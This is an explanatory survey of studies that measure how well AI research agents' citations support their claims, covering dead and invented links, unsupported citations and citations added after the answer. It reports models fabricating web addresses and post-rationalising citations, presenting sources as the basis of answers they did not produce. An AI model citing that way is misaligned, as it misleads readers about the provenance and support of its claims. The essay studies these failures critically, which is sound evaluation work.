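Suppose a report makes ten statements that need a citation. Two have no citation, four have one and four have two, for a total of 12 citations. A checker finds that the cited pages support two of the statements with one citation and all four with two, so citation recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. For two of the four statements with two citations, only one of the pages gives support, so eight of the 12 citations are good and citation precision is 67%.

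The writer can raise precision to 100% by deleting the four bad citations, but deleting them doesn't support any more statements. To raise recall, the writer has to find better sources or make fewer claims.

Both measures depend on what the checker counts. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer cites sources for the word "novel" and for the title, which was already in the question, but not for "three months". Its precision could be perfect even though the fact the reader wanted has no citation.

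Sentences that combine sources are also hard to check. If the researcher agent had cited every page it used for its sentence on PwC's investment in AI, no single page would have supported the whole sentence. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking manuscripts, splits such sentences and compares each reference with the part it is cited for.

### Links that lead nowhere

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 web addresses from the answers and reports of ten models. When an address failed to open, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They called the address stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and hallucinated if it didn't.

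Depending on the model, 5.4% to 18.5% of addresses failed to open and 3.0% to 13.3% were hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rate of both. None of the dead addresses from four of OpenAI's models had an archived copy, which suggests that the models made them up instead of copying them from search results.

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but gaps in the archive push the rates up, because a real page that nobody archived counts as hallucinated. This would raise the rate most for an agent that finds obscure pages, and may explain part of Gemini's 13.3%.

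Newer chatbots seem to do better. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) applied the same categories to conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that 1–2% of cited URLs were hallucinated. But chat answers cite far fewer pages than research reports, so the difference between the two studies isn't a clean measure of change over time.

Rao and colleagues also built a correction tool, urlhealth, which opens a web address and checks the archive if the page is missing. Three models answering 435 expert questions could call the tool and replace the addresses it flagged. The share of addresses that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

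The real dead-link rates are probably a little higher. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked it. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified addresses in a real browser, about 11% were dead. At that rate, GPT-5.1 and Claude would have about two percentage points more dead links, and Gemini about one. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged.

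urlhealth does not check whether the replacement page supports the sentence. A model that swaps a dead link for a live page on the same topic may have removed the only sign of trouble that a reader would have noticed.

Software usually checks academic references by searching databases of papers, which often lack theses, workshop papers and technical reports, so genuine references can look invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* resolved the doubtful cases by hand and estimated that around 0.1% of the references in its sample of AI survey papers were invented, a rate too low to support the projections in its first version.

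An existence check also misses real papers that contradict the claims they are cited for. *MagTrace* (2026) studied claims about the magnetic order of materials. When a model answered from memory, 21 of the 122 cited papers with a readable abstract (17%) had an abstract that contradicted the claim. With a single search, the share was 5%.

### Relevant pages that do not support the sentence

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran the first three checks on reports by 14 models. Their software split each report into sentences and fetched the cited pages. A language model then judged whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table gives the percentage of citations that passed each check.

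| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
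| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

Every model scored lowest on support. Newer models were not reliably better. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2.

Onweller and colleagues call the last column "factual accuracy", but it measures whether the cited sources support the claims. The method may be too harsh, because when a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the model never meant it to cover. The relevance judge read only 5,000 characters of each page, and if the fact judge had the same limit, it would have missed any support further down. The paper describes 130 questions, but every success rate it reports is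 a multiple of one-thirtieth, so each model may have answered only 30.

Searching more made the models' citations worse. With at most two tool calls (searches or page fetches), the sources supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's citations. With ten calls the figure was 45.9%, and with 150 it was 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.6's figure fell from 80.0% to 74.4% and then 57.9%. Nearly all the links worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources. Another possible reason is that longer searches lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support.

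The paper reports an average drop of "approximately 42%", which is the mean of drops of 62 and 22 percentage points. Someone who repeats it as a proportional fall will understate the change, because the two scores fell by 79% and 28% of their starting values.

The result of a check also depends on how it treats partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built on unsolved biomedical questions, examined 4,649 citations of real papers made by three models. The papers fully supported 37.4% of the claims and partly supported another 46.7%, so a yes-or-no check could score the same citations at 37% or 84%. One judge model marked 15.9% of the citations as leading to the wrong paper, and another marked 10.6%.

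### Comparing a model's verdicts with doctors'

SourceCheckup checks the citations in medical answers by breaking each answer into statements and having GPT-4 judge whether the sources support them. *Generating Medical Errors* (Stanford HAI, 2024) describes an early version, which was used to test five models, now old, on 1,200 questions. The best model, GPT-4 with web search, gave working links, but its sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

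Those two figures suggest that the errors cluster. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, only 34% of three-statement answers (0.7³) would be free of errors, and an even smaller share of longer answers would be. But more than half of the answers were free of errors.

In one answer, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send it in both directions and use less energy. The source was on the right topic, so only the third check catches the mistake.

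The developers had doctors review hundreds of statements, and found that GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but a consensus is easier to match than one doctor's judgments because it cancels some individual mistakes. Suppose three doctors each judge 90% of statements correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 82% of statements. Their majority verdict is right 97% of the time, so a model as accurate as one doctor would agree with it on about 88%. A fairer test would compare how often the model and a doctor who took no part in the consensus each agree with it.

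A claim can also fail a check because its citation is misplaced or missing, even if the chatbot didn't invent it. In the study of donated conversations and replayed questions, the citation next to a claim supported 30–46% of claims. Other pages that the chatbot had cited or found supported many of the rest, but at least 15% to 20% had no support in any of them. Those unsupported claims scored lowest for factual accuracy.

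### Reading the whole source

A sentence can match the passage it cites and still overstate the source's findings if the source qualifies them on another page. Singha Roy and colleagues' search for contrary evidence can catch such cases because it covers the full text of every document the report cites.

Research agents often can't include the qualification because it wasn't in the text they retrieved. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model related to Sol, opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the pages it didn't open, Luna relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters.

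Singha Roy and colleagues then had both models write the reports again, giving them the full text of the cited pages, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that were clearly stronger or broader than the evidence.

| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29 | 61 |
| Web search and instructions | 26 | 44 |
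| Full text of the cited pages | 23 | 51 |
| Full text and instructions | 12 | 25 |

The instructions helped most when the model had the evidence it needed to follow them. The percentages are uncertain, since one human annotator flagged only 62% of the conclusions the judge had flagged.

This deeper check also catches unsupported conclusions drawn from several supported findings. One report claimed that combining three ways of making a model more efficient ensures that it stays fast at any size. The sources showed that each method could improve efficiency in some settings, but none tested them together.

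### Following the claim to its original

The first four checks can't detect an error that the cited source copied from elsewhere. For example, a sentence that repeats the claim about beta amyloid in muscle would match any review that makes the same claim.

Some software traces citations further back. *SurveyGen-I* (2025), a system that writes literature surveys, scans the passages it retrieves for citation markers. A model picks out the markers that point to an original contribution, and the system adds the abstracts of those papers to the writing model's input. This would catch many secondary quotations, but an abstract often leaves out the detail in question, and the cited paper may itself be repeating an earlier source. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) proposes following citation paths to the earliest relevant source. Even the earliest source for the lichen figure, however,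 gives no evidence for it.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of research systems, reports that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to the reliability of the source. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that a genuine source that supports the claim can still be inadequate for the reader's purpose because of its date, study design or the people it covered.

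### Citations added after the answer

Wallat and colleagues distinguish a *correct* citation, whose source supports the statement, from a *faithful* one, whose source also helped the model produce the statement. If a model answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then looks for a document that supports the answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this *post-rationalisation*.

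To test for it, they had Command R+, a model trained to cite sources, answer questions from five retrieved passages. They then copied a short phrase from each answer into a passage that did not support it, and asked again. When the altered passage was one the model had judged relevant but not cited, the model cited it in 57% of the cases where the phrase reappeared in the answer. When the passage came from an unrelated document, the model cited it in 12% of such cases.

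Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

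They also measured how often the model would have cited the altered passage without the added words, and subtracted that rate. The remaining effect was 9% to 15% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Their rate is much lower than 57%, but they used a different model and longer phrases, and counted every answer whether or not the phrase reappeared. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers were no more faithful than the model they started from.

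These tests show that models sometimes choose citations by matching words. They don't show that the answer came from memory, since the model may have learned about Ledger from the right passage and then cited the wrong one.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models were answering from memory. They replaced a fact, typically a date, with a false one in every passage and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original fact must have remembered it. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify, depending on the model, and larger models in the same family did it more often. The four largest of the six models attached citations to 89% to 100% of these remembered answers.

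How often a model ignores a false date depends on how absurd the date is. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the date was moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. A model may be right to ignore a date that is more than a century off, so the higher figures probably overstate how often models ignore accurate pages. The largest Qwen model often repeated the false date, gave the one it remembered and said the source looked wrong, which is probably the most useful response for a reader.

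Abbas and colleagues also found that standard entailment software did no better than chance at telling remembered answers from answers based on the passages. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have already written. That explains why the check fails in ordinary use, where the passage does support the sentence. In the experiment, however, the cited passage gave a different date from the remembered answer, so the software also missed a plain contradiction, which is a separate weakness.

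When a reader is checking one sentence, it hardly matters whether the model found the source before or after writing the sentence, as long as the source supports it. The order matters more for a whole report. A model that starts from its own answer and looks for agreement can pass over sources that disagree, much as the specialists in Greenberg's network did, even if every citation it gives is correct.

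### True statements in a misleading order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether checkers detect when true statements add up to a false story. They had GPT-4o mini split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events within each summary, and had the model write them up as a new narrative. In their opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The altered version makes it seem that her evening with John provoked the violence.

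One test measured how often each checker scored an accurate summary above a shuffled one, where guessing would give 50%. FactScore, which checks facts one at a time, reached 50.5%. Methods that check sentence by sentence reached 51.6% to 56.6%. GPT-4o mini, which compared the whole summary with the source, reached 64.2%. These checkers are now old, and current models may do better when comparing whole texts, but a method that checks each fact separately ignores the order of the facts.

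Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions, checks each one and then compares the order of the events with the source. Its score is

α × *E* × *O* + (1 − α) × *D*,

where α is the share of facts that are events, *E* and *D* are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, and *O* is one minus the share of pairs of events in the wrong order. If a summary puts Amy's evening with John before the violence and the breakup, two of the three pairs are wrong, so *O* is 1/3. With no descriptions, the score is 1/3, although all three events are true. On the full test, DoveScore reached 65.3%, barely above GPT-4o mini reading the whole text.

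### Which check catches which error

The table shows which errors each check should catch if it works properly. The entries are judgements based on the cases above. A dash means an earlier check has already caught the error.

| Error | Exists | On topic | Passage | Whole source | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Unsupported claim | No | Sometimes | Yes | – | – |
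| Overgeneralisation | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | – |
| Secondary quotation | No | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Inherited error | No | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| Imported definition | No | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| Unsupported inference from two supported sentences | No | No | No | No | No |

The last row covers conclusions that no sentence states, such as the link between Typhoon Hinnamnor and climate change, so a checker would have to write them out before checking them.

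An imported definition passes the third check because a real source supports it. PlainQAFact, which looks up added explanations in reference works, would probably accept it too. Reading the whole original source helps only if the checker also compares the imported definition with the author's own definition and uses of the term.

None of these studies planted an imported definition in a report to test whether a checker would flag it. Wu and Xiao's contracts would suit such a test because they contain the correct definitions. A researcher could write summaries of the reporting clause that give "Trademarks" its ordinary meaning, then have the checker compare them first with the clause alone and then with the whole contract, including Exhibit A.
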